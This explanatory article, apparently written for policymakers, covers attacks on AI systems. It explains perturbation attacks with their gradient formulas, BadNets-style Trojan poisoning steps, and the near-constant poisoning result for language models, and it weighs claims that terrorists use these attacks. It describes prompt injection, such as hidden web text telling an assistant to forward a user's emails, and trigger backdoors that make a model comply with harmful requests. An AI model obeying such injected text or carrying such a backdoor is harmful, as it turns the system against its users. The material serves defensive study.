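# Attacks on AI systems by hostile actors, including terrorist groups

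## What counts as an attack on AI, and what is claimed?

An attack on AI is an act meant to make an AI system misbehave, leak information or stop working. The field that studies such attacks, adversarial machine learning, is well over a decade old. Two kinds come up most often in security policy. In a perturbation attack, someone changes an input, such as a photograph or a road sign, so that a trained model gets it wrong. In a Trojan attack, someone plants hidden behaviour in a model, and the behaviour appears only when a chosen word, pattern or object is present.

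People who write about AI security often add that hostile actors, including terrorist groups, are starting to use these attacks. An experiment in which a model fails can be evidence that an attack works, but not that hostile actors are using it.

### How a model learns, and where an attacker can reach it

A machine-learning model is a set of adjustable numbers, called parameters, plus a procedure that uses them to turn an input into an output. To make a model that recognises stop signs, developers collect thousands of labelled photographs instead of writing rules. A training program compares the model's output on each photograph with the correct label, then adjusts the parameters to reduce the error. After enough rounds, the parameters capture patterns of colour and shape that go with stop signs, and the model can label new photographs. Developers make chatbots in a similar way, by training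 a model to predict the next piece of text across an enormous body of writing, then training it further on examples of good answers. In both cases, training picks up whatever patterns the data contain, including unwanted ones, as Lohn explained in *Hacking AI* (2020), a primer for policymakers.

An attacker can reach this process in four places. The training data often come from the public web, so an outsider can add to them without breaking into anything. The finished model is a file on a computer, which an intruder can copy, alter or replace. The input comes from outside, as a camera image, a spoken command or a web page that a chatbot reads for its user. The fourth place is the ordinary software that loads the model, feeds it data and acts on the result.

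*Securing AI Systems*, a guide from the Japan AI Safety Institute (Kiribuchi, Zenitani and Semitsu, 2025), separates a training environment from an operation environment, but assumes that developers keep retraining on data gathered in operation. Where they do, an attacker without access to the training servers may still influence the next version of a model through what they feed to the current one.

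### The kinds of attack

| Attack | What the attacker does | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Perturbation attack (evasion attack) | Changes an input so that a trained model gets it wrong | A few pieces of tape lead a car's vision model to label a stop sign as a speed limit |
| Trojan (backdoor) | Plants hidden behaviour in a model that appears only when a chosen trigger is present | A drone's model finds targets normally but ignores any vehicle with a certain marking |
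| Data poisoning | Puts chosen material into the data a model learns from, to change what it learns | Photographs of Bob labelled "Alice" teach a door camera to admit Bob as Alice |
| Prompt injection | Hides instructions in text that an AI system reads, so that it obeys the attacker instead of its user | Concealed text on a web page tells a visiting AI assistant to forward its user's emails |
| Jailbreak | Words a request so that a model gives help its developers trained it to refuse | A user rephrases a request for malicious code until a chatbot supplies it |
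| Model extraction (distillation) | Queries a model at scale in order to train a copy of it | A rival firm sends a chatbot millions of questions and trains its own on the answers |
| Supply-chain attack | Compromises software, data or models that a victim takes from someone else | A company builds its product on a free model that a stranger has tampered with |

A trigger is the word, pattern or object that activates a Trojan. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), the reference taxonomy of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), states that a trigger has to be rare in normal use, because one that appeared often would reveal the Trojan.

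Some of these names describe a method and others a result, so they overlap. Data poisoning is a method, and a Trojan is one possible result. But an attacker can also poison data to make a model worse, or plant a Trojan without poisoning any data by swapping the model file. Specialists also have trouble classifying attacks. Kiribuchi and colleagues complain that NIST's scheme lists model poisoning under three separate codes, and they instead sort attacks into eleven types by technique.

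Usage also varies. NIST's glossary applies "prompt injection" even to text that users type in themselves. The table uses the term more narrowly, for attacks that turn a system against its user, to distinguish them from jailbreaks, in which the user defeats the developer's restrictions. "Distillation" can also refer to the legitimate and routine practice of companies training small models on the output of their own larger ones. The vocabulary is still changing, and in November 2026 NIST (2026) released a draft revision that concentrates on agentic systems, meaning AI that takes actions with software tools on someone's behalf. A successful prompt injection in such a system can cause a wrong payment, not just a wrong answer.

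Attackers can use the same technique for different aims. Marcus Comiter's *Attacking Artificial Intelligence* (Harvard's Belfer Center, 2019) lists three: causing damage, hiding something, and destroying an operator's faith in a system. In his example of the last, an attacker fools a security camera into treating stray cats as intruders until the guards tire of false alarms and switch it off. He also notes that some attackers have a good cause. Patterned glasses that defeat face recognition could help a kidnapper avoid the police or a Uyghur avoid the Chinese state's cameras. So the technique alone does not identify a threat actor, the usual term for a person, group or state that carries out or intends hostile acts.

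### Attacking AI, attacking software, and using AI

Perturbation attacks and Trojans target a model's learned behaviour. The software in the car that misreads the taped stop sign runs exactly as its programmers wrote it, and the fault lies in the patterns that training produced. Lohn therefore compares these weaknesses to hardware flaws, which are hard to fix, rather than to software flaws, which a company can patch.

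A break-in at an AI company is a different matter, even if the thieves steal a model, and so is a booby-trapped file. The *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report* (2026), which concludes a US intelligence research programme on detecting Trojans, describes malicious models in public repositories, where developers share models for free. Those files ran hostile code on the victim's machine. They contained no hidden triggers, and the harm did not come from anything the models had learned. This was conventional malware in a file format that AI developers trust. It counts as a supply-chain attack, but not as evidence that anyone is planting Trojans in the machine-learning sense. The two are easy to confuse because the word "Trojan" is used for both.

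Another category is the use of AI to attack something else. In the second *International AI Safety Report*, Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) note growing evidence that criminals and state-linked groups use AI tools to help with cyberattacks. In those operations the AI works normally, and the victim is, for example, a bank or ministry.

Writing about terrorism mixes these meanings more than most writing does. CREST's *Technology evolves the tactics*, a commentary from a British security research centre, concludes that "the adoption of AI by terrorist groups is here", but its examples are of extremists generating songs and posters. ADF Magazine (2026), a defence periodical covering Africa, likewise finds that AI has so far helped terrorist groups with propaganda and communication. It mentions an AI workshop that a media group associated with al-Qaida announced in February 2024, and reports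 a warning that some extremists talk of "self-driving car bombs". Even a self-driving car bomb would be a use of AI rather than an attack on it, because it needs the car's vision model to work properly, whereas a perturbation attack needs the model to fail.

A jailbreak can be both an attack on AI and a way to use AI against another target. Someone who tricks a chatbot into helping with a weapon, for example, has made an AI system misbehave in order to harm something else. A record of extremists jailbreaking chatbots would therefore count as attacking AI only in a limited sense, and would provide little evidence about whether the same people could alter a camera's view or corrupt a model in training.

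### Where the claim comes from

By 2019 it was already standard in Washington to pair perturbations with Trojans. *The 3 major security threats to AI* (Strout, 2019) reported a talk that September by Jason Matheny, a former head of the US intelligence community's research agency, who had just founded Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET). Matheny named three attacks for developers to consider: adversarial examples (the altered inputs of a perturbation attack), Trojans, and model inversion, which recovers information about a model's training data. He said many current techniques "were built without intelligent adversaries in mind". His warning was about the technology and did not specify who the adversaries would be.

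Comiter's report, published the same year, opens with a terrorist who needs only electrical tape and good walking shoes to make self-driving cars read stop signs as green lights. He makes a more considered argument in his chapter on content filters, the automated systems that social networks use to find and remove banned material. He argued that the Islamic State group (ISIS) had recruited successfully on social media and that future groups would copy it. If those groups met better filters, they were "likely to be the first adopters of AI attacks against these filters", altering propaganda images in ways no human viewer would notice so that the filters would miss them.

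That is a conditional forecast. The attacks Comiter cites on road signs, face recognition and object detectors are researchers' demonstrations, although he writes elsewhere that the danger is "already here". In his real-world case, an Uber test car killed a pedestrian in Tempe, Arizona, after its software failed to detect her, but nobody had attacked the car. As evidence that amateurs could carry out such attacks, he cites deepfakes, a comparably difficult technique that spread to people with no technical skill once someone packaged it as an app. The analogy is a fair reason to expect the tools to spread, but weaker evidence that terrorists would want them.

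Lohn, writing for CSET the following year, told developers to expect adversaries to be "adept at finding and exploiting weaknesses", and judged that attacks on machine learning were "likely to become common in the future". The adversaries he has in mind are mostly the rivals a defence ministry worries about, and he does not single out terrorist groups. His evidence again consists of demonstrations. In 2019 the Chinese company Tencent showed that it could make a Tesla veer by placing a small sticker on the road. Lohn's own team altered a photograph of a Georgetown building so slightly that the two versions look identical to a person. An image classifier labelled the original a castle with 85.8 percent confidence and the altered version a triceratops with 99.9 percent. Lohn argues that attackers will probably exploit these weaknesses because they have usually exploited those of older computer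 systems.

*AI Integrity* (Banerjee and Aarne, 2026) makes the strongest claim about the present, stating that attacks on the integrity of AI models "are already occurring in the wild". In its example from 2025, a security researcher known as Pliny the Liberator placed text in public code repositories. The Chinese model DeepSeek R1 was trained on that text, which created a backdoor that let users get around the model's safety restrictions. The model was in public use, but the attack was the work of one researcher probing a system, and the paper presents it as a hint of what a state or terrorist organisation might do with more effort. The paper lists terrorist organisations as one of four threat actors, alongside nation-states, company insiders and misaligned AI systems. It rates an attempt by terrorists as moderately likely but reports no actual terrorist attack. Its most detailed attack,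 by Chinese intelligence on an AI coding tool, is a hypothetical set in 2028.

None of these sources supports the claim that terrorist groups are already starting to attack AI. The sources' forecasts of such attacks may still turn out to be right.

### Four claims in one

The popular claim combines four others: that attacks on AI systems work, that hostile actors use them, that terrorist groups are among those actors, and that use is growing. Some of these could be true while others are false. Criminals could be attacking AI systems every week even if no terrorist group had ever tried it, and an attack could work for ten years without any hostile actor using it.

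Experiments like Lohn's and Tencent's are the right kind of evidence for whether the attacks work, but they can make attacks look more effective than they would be in practice. Lohn's team had an exact copy of the model they fooled, which an outsider may lack. They also fooled the model by itself, whereas a real car might stop at the junction anyway because its laser detects crossing traffic. In a persuasive experiment, someone without inside access would attack a complete system in ordinary use.

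A claim that hostile actors use these attacks needs incidents as evidence. To count, an incident must involve a live system, an attacker who meant harm or gain, and an attack that acted on what the model had learned or was told. A stolen password would not meet the last condition. The DeepSeek case meets every condition except intent to harm or gain. The TrojAI report describes a relevant search, in which researchers ran Trojan detectors on models from public repositories and identified no coordinated attacks on widely deployed systems. A single hostile incident would show that somebody had tried the method, but a claim of adoption, meaning repeated and deliberate use in real operations, needs a series of incidents.

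A claim that terrorist groups attack AI systems needs evidence linking a particular organisation or its followers to such attacks. An attack that investigators traced to a group would be conclusive. Without one, a court record or a seized manual might show members testing a perturbation on a content filter. Chatter in a group's channels would show interest, which is useful to know but much weaker evidence. Propaganda made with an image generator is not evidence of attacks on AI.

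Growth is the hardest of the four to establish, because it needs counts that are comparable from year to year. *Cyber Threat Intelligence for Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026) cites a study that documented 89 real-world attack scenarios from the AI Incident Database and MITRE ATLAS, a public catalogue of attacks on AI. The paper cautions that many attacks go unreported or are discovered only after deployment. The figure is also a running total, so it doesn't show whether attacks are becoming more frequent, and ATLAS includes researchers' exercises as well as criminal operations. Vassilev and colleagues write that the attacks' "sophistication and impacts have been increasing steadily", but the same sentence refers to attacks that people have *demonstrated* under real-world conditions, so it could be true just because researchers have become better at demonstrations. Even comparable yearly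 counts of hostile incidents would have to be compared with the number of AI systems in use, which has grown enormously. If incidents doubled in a year while deployments tripled, the risk to any one system would have fallen.

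## How do perturbation attacks work?

The simplest image classifier is a linear one. It multiplies the brightness of each pixel by a weight learned in training, then adds up the results to get a score. If the score is above zero, the classifier labels the picture "stop sign", and otherwise "something else". Each pixel contributes very little, but an attacker who knows the weights can change every pixel slightly in whichever direction moves the score toward the wrong label. Across thousands of pixels, these small changes can add up to enough to flip the label.

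### The arithmetic of a small change

In symbols, the score of an image is

s = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + wₙxₙ + b

where xᵢ is the brightness of pixel i on a scale from 0 (black) to 1 (white), wᵢ is its weight and b is a constant. Suppose the attacker may change each pixel by at most a small amount ε. To raise the score as far as possible, they add ε to every pixel with a positive weight and subtract ε from every pixel with a negative one. Either way, pixel i raises the score by ε|wᵢ|, so the total is

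shift = ε(|w₁| + |w₂| + … + |wₙ|) = ε × m × n

where m is the average absolute weight and n is the number of pixels. Reversing every change lowers the score by the same amount.

Suppose an image has 10,000 pixels, the classifier's weights have an average absolute value of 0.01, and ε = 0.02. The absolute weights add up to 100, so the score shifts by 0.02 × 100 = 2.0. A stop sign that scored 1.5 now scores −0.5, and the classifier labels it as something else. Digital images usually have 256 levels of brightness, so a change of 0.02 is about five levels, which most people would not notice.

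Random noise of the same size barely changes the score, because the increases and decreases it causes mostly cancel out. If every weight in the example has a size of 0.01, random changes of plus or minus 0.02 typically move the score by about 0.02, a hundredth of the change the attacker achieves. A classifier can therefore label grainy photographs accurately and still mislabel an altered picture that looks clean.

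Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy proposed this explanation in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (2014). They tested it on a linear model that distinguished handwritten 3s from 7s with a 1.6 percent error rate. With ε at 0.25, the error rate rose to 99 percent. People can see a change that large, but they can still read the digits.

### From linear models to deep networks

In a deep network the image passes through many layers, so a pixel has no fixed weight. But for any particular image, one can calculate how much the output would change if a given pixel became slightly brighter. The list of those sensitivities is the gradient, and for small changes it does the job of the weights. Goodfellow and colleagues' formula for the perturbation η is

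η = ε × sign(∇ₓJ(θ, x, y))

Here J is the error that a model with parameters θ makes on image x, whose correct label is y. The gradient of that error with respect to the pixels is ∇ₓJ, and "sign" keeps only its direction, up or down, for each pixel. Developers train a model by using gradients to adjust its parameters so that the error falls. The attacker runs nearly the same calculation but adjusts the image instead, so that the error rises.

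A network that read handwritten digits got 89.4 percent of the altered images wrong, with an average confidence of 97.6 percent. So an operator can't rely on low confidence as a sign of an attack.

Goodfellow and colleagues argued that engineers favour almost linear components because they are easier to train, and that this leaves deep networks open to the same attack as a linear model. Many researchers at the time instead blamed these failures on the networks' extreme non-linearity. The success of such a crude method is good evidence for Goodfellow's view, since a straight-line approximation would fail on a sharply curved function. Networks are still somewhat non-linear, so later attacks take many small steps and recalculate the gradient after each. *Adversarial Machine Learning: A 20-Year Survey* (Tekeste, Al-Hussaeni and colleagues, 2026) describes one such method, projected gradient descent,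 as a reference point for gradient-based attackers.

### What the attacker must have

The attacks described so far assume that the attacker has the model, which specialists call white-box access. They need no queries to the victim's system, and the basic version takes little more computing than one step of training. They also take little skill. *AI-Driven Cybersecurity Threats* (Erukude, Marella and Veluru, 2026) lists free toolkits, including IBM's Adversarial Robustness Toolbox, that contain dozens of ready-made attacks on image, text and audio models. The main obstacle is getting the model. The attacker can simply download it if it is public, but may need to break in and steal it if it is secret.

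An attacker who can only submit inputs and see the answers has black-box access and must estimate the gradient by trial. The simplest method is to change one pixel at a time and watch the score, which for the 10,000-pixel image would take 10,001 queries per estimate. Better methods change the whole image at random many times and average the results. They need fewer queries, but the attack still takes time and risks detection, and it is harder if the service charges for queries, limits them or looks for series of near-identical images. A system that returns only a label rather than a score reveals less per query. If the target is a car, each query may require printing a new sign and driving past it again.

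The remaining option is to attack a similar model, called a surrogate, and hope that the result carries over. It often does, because models trained for the same task tend to learn similar weights. This transfer attack needs no queries to the target, but it takes more skill and its success varies widely. In *T2I-Based Physical-World Appearance Attack against Traffic Sign Recognition Systems in Autonomous Driving*, Ma, Wang and colleagues (2025) compared several attacks designed to make a detector see a stop sign where there is none. In 1,000 simulated scenes, an older attack succeeded 98.6 percent of the time against the detector its designers had used as a surrogate, but between 0.5 and 20.4 percent of the time against seven others. Ma and colleagues' own attack succeeded 82.2 percent of the time on its surrogate and between 42 and 100 percent on the others. They designed it on a single data-centre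 graphics processor, which can be rented.

### What changes outside the computer

The attacker in the stop-sign example controlled every pixel, but an attacker on a road controls only the surface of an object, which the camera sees from changing distances and angles and in varying light. A printer also can't reliably reproduce a difference of five brightness levels, and blur and sensor noise would hide it even if it could. Physical attacks therefore usually make large, visible changes to a small area, such as by adding a sticker. The designer tests each candidate pattern on many simulated views and keeps what works on average.

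How well these attacks work depends a lot on the details. In *The Outline of Deception* (2025), researchers printed road signs with altered edges and photographed them from various positions. Close to 80 percent of attempts succeeded against a model they had full access to, and the rate was similar across viewing angles, but the signs were printed on A4 paper, much smaller than real ones. The wrong answer the attacker wants also matters. *Targeted Physical Evasion Attacks in the Near-Infrared Domain* (2025) tested several misreadings. Making a model read a stop sign as a speed-limit sign, as in the standard example of tape on a stop sign, was the hardest, probably because the two signs look so different.

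Most of these experiments use researchers' own models, and attacks on cars that people can buy have been much less successful. In *Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition*, Wang, Xie and colleagues (2024) tested published sticker attacks that hide a sign from the detector on four commercial car models from best-selling US brands. Of 30 combinations of sign, attack, surrogate model and car, 28 had no effect. The overall success rate was 6.67 percent, compared with an average of 51.6 percent in the original papers. Their reproductions did about as well as the originals, or better, on the original researchers' models, so poor copying doesn't explain the gap. However, an attack worked every time against one car function.

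Wang and colleagues traced part of the gap to a design feature of the cars. Once the software detects a sign, it remembers the sign and its location until the car has passed it. An attacker must therefore fool the detector every time it might register a stop sign to hide it, but needs to succeed only once to make a false sign appear. Suppose the detector has ten chances to register a sign and, for simplicity, that the results are independent. A hiding attack that works 90 percent of the time on each chance succeeds overall with probability 0.9¹⁰, or about 35 percent. A false-sign attack that works only 10 percent of the time on each chance succeeds overall with probability 1 − 0.9¹⁰, or about 65 percent.

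Ma and colleagues' attack is of the second type, and it did far better. They used an image generator to design pictures that a detector classifies as a traffic sign but that look like graffiti or advertising to people. They printed the pictures as posters 60 centimetres square and filmed them outdoors at distances from 30 metres down to zero, at several angles, in sun, under cloud and at night. Overall, the detector reported the false sign in 83.3 percent of video frames. It reported the false stop sign in 85.4 percent of frames in sunshine but only 47.8 percent at night, and a false 5 km/h limit in more than 96 percent in all three conditions. They then drove two production cars past the posters, ten times for each arrangement, without access to the cars' software. The false sign appeared on the car's display in 97 percent of passes.

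That is strong evidence that an outsider can fool a commercial system. But the road test recorded what the cars displayed, and the emergency stops the team reported happened in a simulator. The disguise was also imperfect. Of 121 people who judged the pictures, only 41 percent thought the team's designs were likely to appear in daily life. Someone who wants cars to register a false speed limit could put up an ordinary speed-limit sign without using machine learning, and the poster's only advantage over that sign is that most human drivers would ignore the poster.

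### Defences and what they cost

The most widely used defence is adversarial training, in which developers attack their own model while they train it. For each training image x, they search for the change δ, within the limit ε, that causes the largest error, and then adjust the parameters θ to reduce that error:

minimise over θ the average of [ the largest J(θ, x + δ, y) with every |δᵢ| ≤ ε ]

In Goodfellow and colleagues' early version of adversarial training, a digit-reading network's error rate on altered images fell from 89.4 to 17.9 percent. The method takes a lot of computation because every round of training includes an attack. It also doesn't guarantee that the network will resist every attack, since the search for harmful changes to an image may miss the worst one.

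Adversarial training also reduces accuracy on unaltered images. Bunzel (2026), in *VanillaBench*, compared 186 adversarially trained models with ordinary ones and found that none matched the best ordinary model on such images. On ImageNet, a standard test with a thousand categories of object, the adversarially trained models averaged 8.5 percentage points below ordinary models of the same design. The most robust ImageNet model in the comparison, from 2024, classifies 78.8 percent of unaltered images correctly, compared with 91 percent for the best ordinary model. The loss of accuracy affects everyday use, while the added robustness helps only during an attack, so whether adversarial training is worthwhile depends on how likely an attack is.

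Measured accuracy under attack depends on which attack the tester used. *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization* (2026) reports that one robust ImageNet classifier got 48.4 percent right under a 100-step gradient attack and 42.4 percent under AutoAttack, a stronger combination of several methods. For this reason, RobustBench, the leaderboard that supplied Bunzel's models, uses AutoAttack as its standard test. According to RobustBench, there are more than 3,000 papers on the subject, and it is unclear which of the proposed defences work. Brau, Piras and colleagues (2026), in *Lipschitz Thinking*, write that a new defence is usually shown to stop the known attacks, and then stronger or better-tuned ones weaken it.

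Certified robustness is an attempt to escape that cycle by proving that no change below a stated size can alter the answer. For the linear classifier above, the proof takes a single division. The picture scored 1.5 and the absolute values of the weights sum to 100, so no change smaller than 1.5 / 100 = 0.015 per pixel can flip the label.

For deep networks, the equivalent of that sum is the Lipschitz constant L, the most that the output can change per unit of change in the input. If the winning label beats the runner-up by a margin M, the answer is safe against any change shorter than

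radius = M / (L√2)

The length of a change here is the square root of the sum of the squared changes to all the pixels. Ordinary networks also have such a constant, but the bounds that engineers can calculate quickly are so high that the guaranteed radius is close to zero. Certified networks therefore use layers with a constant of at most 1 and are trained for large margins. Randomised smoothing instead adds random noise to many copies of an image and takes the network's most common answer. It works with any model, but it needs many runs for each answer and its guarantee is only probabilistic. Both methods guarantee only that small changes won't alter the answer, which may still be wrong.

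The table compares Bunzel's best adversarially trained models with certified networks from *LipNeXt* (Hu, Hu and Fredrikson, 2026). The largest certified network has two billion parameters. CIFAR-10 is an easier test, with small pictures in ten categories.

| Defence and test | Correct on unaltered images | Correct under attack, or certified | Permitted change | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial training, ImageNet | 78.8% | 62.1% under attack | 4/255 per pixel | Bunzel |
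| Adversarial training, CIFAR-10 | 93.6% | 75.3% under attack | 8/255 per pixel | Bunzel |
| Certified network, ImageNet | 57.0% | 41.2% certified | Length 36/255 | Hu and colleagues |
| Certified network, ImageNet | 41.0% | 22.4% certified | Length 1 | Hu and colleagues |
| Certified network, CIFAR-10 | 92.7% | 81.7% certified | Length 36/255 | Hu and colleagues |

The two kinds of row are not directly comparable because the permitted changes differ so much. In the example with 10,000 pixels, changing each by 0.02 gives a length of 0.02 × √10,000 = 2, which is twice the larger certified radius and about fourteen times the smaller one. A sticker that turns just 100 pixels from black to white gives a length of 10, so none of these guarantees would cover a piece of tape on a stop sign.

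*Distilling Vision-Language Models for Robust Traffic Sign Perception in Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) tested a defence against stickers on a real speed-limit sign. The researchers attached two printed bars, covering about 19 percent of the surface, and photographed the sign from four distances. Four ordinary models read it correctly in 6 of 16 cases. When trained with guidance from a larger image-and-text model, the same four model designs read it correctly in 12 of 16. However, the sample is tiny, and the longest distance was under five metres. The researchers also designed the bars to fool other models, so an attacker who tailored them to the defended models might do better.

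### Language models and image-and-text models

Words can't be changed by tiny amounts the way a pixel's brightness can, so an attacker working with text has to swap, misspell, add or rephrase words while keeping the meaning the same for a human reader. The arithmetic can still be identical to that of an attack on images. Tekeste and colleagues recount that some of the earliest research in the field, in the mid-2000s, concerned spam filters that gave each word a weight and added up the weights. A sender could add harmless words to a message until the total fell below the filter's threshold.

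Large language models turn each piece of text into a list of numbers before they process it. An attacker who has the model can calculate a gradient for those numbers, but must then find real words that move them in the right direction, so the search is slower than it is for images. Attackers often don't need this search. Tekeste and colleagues describe a shift from fine-grained perturbation towards prompt injection and jailbreaks, in which the attacker writes ordinary sentences and needs no mathematics. A limit like ε doesn't apply well to those attacks, and their survey lists certified robustness for language among the field's gaps.

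Attackers can also alter a picture so that a model that takes in both images and text describes the scene wrongly or gives bad advice about it. Developers are now building such models into self-driving systems. The *Technical Report on the CVPR 2026@AdvML Workshop Challenge* (2026), from a contest to attack these driving models, explains that they are harder targets than a plain classifier because the model combines six camera views, so a disturbance in one may not be enough, and because it composes an answer in words instead of choosing from a fixed list. In the second phase, the organisers also hid the target model, so contestants had to rely on transfer. *Comparative Analysis of Patch Attack on VLM-Based Autonomous Driving Architectures* (2026) compares several driving models of this type in a simulator. Its patches were designed by an optimiser that queried the models but had no access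 to their parameters.

Certificates for these models are far behind those for older image networks. Nearly all of the models are transformers, which multiply the input by itself to compute how much each part should influence every other part. As a result, a standard attention layer has no finite Lipschitz constant. Brau and colleagues know of no transformer that anyone has certified at comparable radii.

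## How do Trojan attacks work?

A Trojan attacker adds a pattern to the model, whereas a perturbation attack exploits patterns the model learned in untampered training. The Trojan attacker therefore has to influence the training, or replace the finished model, before the victim uses it. Because they add the pattern themselves, they can choose its trigger, such as a plain yellow note, while a sticker for a perturbation attack has to carry whatever design happens to fool the model.

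### How a model learns a trigger

Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg (2017), in *BadNets*, gave the classic demonstration, using image classifiers. In general terms, the attack has four steps:

1. The attacker chooses a trigger that almost never occurs in ordinary pictures, and the wrong answer it should produce.
2. They copy some of the training pictures, add the trigger to each copy and change its label to the wrong answer.
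3. Training runs as usual on the mixture. The ordinary pictures teach the model its task. The copies differ from them only in the trigger, so the model can reduce its error on the copies only by learning to respond to the trigger.
4. In use, the model works normally until someone shows it the trigger.

In the notation used for perturbation attacks, training now looks for the parameters θ that

minimise [ the sum of J(θ, x, y) over ordinary pictures ] + [ the sum of J(θ, x with trigger, y*) over altered copies ]

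where y* is the attacker's chosen answer.

The linear stop-sign classifier shows why the two goals need not conflict. Suppose one corner pixel is black, with a brightness of 0, in every ordinary photograph. The classifier multiplies that pixel's weight by zero, so the weight has no effect on ordinary photographs. In the altered copies, the pixel is white, with a brightness of 1, and the label is "something else", so training pushes the weight down, say to −5. A stop sign that scored 1.5 now scores −3.5 if its corner pixel is white, while ordinary photographs score the same as before. Training on more ordinary photographs wouldn't repair the fault, because training corrects a weight in proportion to its pixel's brightness, which is zero in those photographs.

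Deep networks can learn more elaborate rules than linear classifiers can. In one of Gu and colleagues' tests, a single bright pixel in the corner made a deep network read each handwritten digit as the next one up, so that a 3 became a 4. A linear classifier couldn't learn this rule in general, because the trigger would shift its scores by the same amount whatever the picture showed. The deep network gave the attacker's answer for more than 99 percent of pictures with the trigger. On ordinary pictures its error rate was 0.48 percent, compared with 0.50 percent for a network trained without tampering. The team found that some filters in the network's first layer did nothing but detect the trigger.

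### The two measures

Researchers judge a Trojan by two numbers:

attack success rate = inputs with the trigger that produce the chosen behaviour / all inputs with the trigger

clean accuracy = inputs without the trigger that the model handles correctly / all inputs without the trigger

An attacker needs both the attack's success rate and the model's accuracy on ordinary inputs to be high. A classifier that labels every sign a speed limit has a perfect success rate, but nobody would install it because it misreads every other kind of sign.

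Gu and colleagues trained road-sign detectors to classify a stop sign as a speed-limit sign when it carried a mark about the size of a Post-it note.

| Detector | Clean accuracy | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Honestly trained | 90.0% | – |
| Trigger: yellow square | 89.3% | 90.3% |
| Trigger: picture of a bomb | 87.1% | 94.2% |
| Trigger: picture of a flower | 90.2% | 93.7% |

A buyer who tested only average accuracy would have had little reason to reject the detectors with the yellow-square or flower trigger. The backdoor with the bomb-image trigger was easier to notice because that detector's accuracy on ordinary speed-limit signs fell from 88.3 to 76.3 percent. The team also stuck a real yellow note on a stop sign near their office, and the detector labelled it a speed-limit sign with 95 percent confidence. They tested only one photograph, so the result doesn't show whether the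 attack works at other distances or in other weather.

The measures need more careful reading for language models. "Clean accuracy" may mean only that the planted behaviour does not appear without the trigger, in which case researchers have to test the model's general ability separately. Success rates also depend on how many tries the model gets. Some studies count a success if the behaviour appears at least once in 32 tries. By that standard, a model that misbehaved in 8 percent of single tries could score 1 − 0.92³², or about 93 percent.

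### Four ways in

| Route | Access | Skill | Control over the result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poisoning public data | The ability to post on the web | Little to post text, much more to get it past filters and make the behaviour last | Weak: the attacker can't choose which developer collects the text, or when |
| Poisoning private fine-tuning data | An insider, a contractor or a break-in | Moderate: the examples have to pass review | Fairly strong: the dataset is small and the training comes late |
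| Publishing a tampered model | None to the victim's systems, but the victim has to choose the model | The ability to train a model that people want | Complete until release, weaker once users retrain it |
| Swapping a model file | The ability to alter files where the victim stores or downloads the model | Intrusion skills, plus a convincing substitute model | Almost complete, including the victim and the timing |

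Public data matter most for pretraining, the long first stage when a language model learns from web text. Banerjee and Aarne call poisoning at this stage "spray and pray" because the attacker can't precisely control whether the text gets past the filters, ends up in training or has the intended effect.

Fine-tuning, the later training on examples of good answers, uses data that companies mostly keep private. Banerjee and Aarne think companies probably vet this data less strictly than web text. An attacker who gets inside the company can also study its filters and write examples that pass them. The attacker may not need many examples. In its review of earlier backdoor research, *The 'Sure' Trap* (2025) describes tens of poisoned samples as a common requirement. Outsiders have one partial way to influence training, which is to rate a chatbot's answers as users, because a developer may train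 on those ratings.

Someone who publishes a tampered model can test it thoroughly first but cannot control what happens to it afterward, and users often retrain downloaded models for their own purposes. Gu and colleagues simulated this by retraining a tampered detector of American road signs on clean pictures of Swedish ones. The retrained detector correctly identified 74.9 percent of ordinary Swedish signs and 61.6 percent of those with the trigger. When the researchers amplified the part of the original network that responded to the trigger, the figures fell to 68.3 and 45.1 percent. The Trojan therefore partly survived retraining, but strengthening it also reduced accuracy on ordinary signs, which a user might notice. After retraining, the trigger made mistakes more likely in general but no longer produced a particular wrong answer.

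Swapping a file avoids that uncertainty, but the attacker has to break into the right place. A fairly simple countermeasure is a checksum, a short code computed from a file's contents that changes if anyone alters the file. Banerjee and Aarne recommend that developers record and sign checksums at each stage of a model's development. Checksums don't help if the publisher itself created the tampered model, because the file is exactly what the publisher meant to release.

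### How much poison does it take?

Earlier research on poisoning pretraining data assumed that an attacker controlled a fixed share of it, typically 0.1 percent. Under that assumption, large models looked safe because developers train them on so much text that an attacker would struggle to poison enough of it. In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) tested whether an attack's success depends on that share.

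The researchers trained language models with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion parameters from scratch. The standard amount of text was about 20 tokens per parameter, where a token is a word or part of a word. They scattered 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents at random through this text. For the two smaller sizes, they also tried half and double the amount of clean text. They trained a model three times for each setup, making 72 models in total. Each poisoned document contained ordinary text, then the trigger, then random gibberish, to teach the model to produce gibberish after the trigger.

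The team measured success by perplexity, which is higher the less predictable a text is. They counted an attack as working if perplexity rose by more than 50 after the trigger. With 250 documents, the rise exceeded 200 at every model size, but with 100 the attack failed.

The poisoned documents averaged 1,680 tokens, so 250 of them make 420,000 tokens. As a share of the training data, that is

for the 13-billion-parameter model: 420,000 / 260 billion = 0.00016 percent

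for the 600-million-parameter model: 420,000 / 12 billion = 0.0035 percent

The attack affected the larger model just as badly, even though poisoned documents made up less than one-twentieth as large a share of its training data. If an attacker had to poison 0.1 percent of the data, as previously assumed, the larger model would have required about 155,000 documents of that length.

In further experiments, Souly and colleagues taught an existing model to switch from English to German when a trigger appeared. Success again depended mainly on the number of poisoned examples. They then fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, an open model from Meta, to comply with harmful requests only when a trigger was present. Increasing the clean data from 1,000 to 100,000 examples made little difference to the attack's success. Tests with OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo gave similar results.

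One reason, as the corner pixel example suggests, is that even large amounts of clean data do little to weaken the link between the trigger and the planted behaviour, because they never contain the trigger. They do weaken it slightly in a deep network, where the same parameters serve many purposes, and the German-switching backdoor faded slowly when training continued on clean text. Another factor, according to Souly and colleagues, is that larger models learn more from each example.

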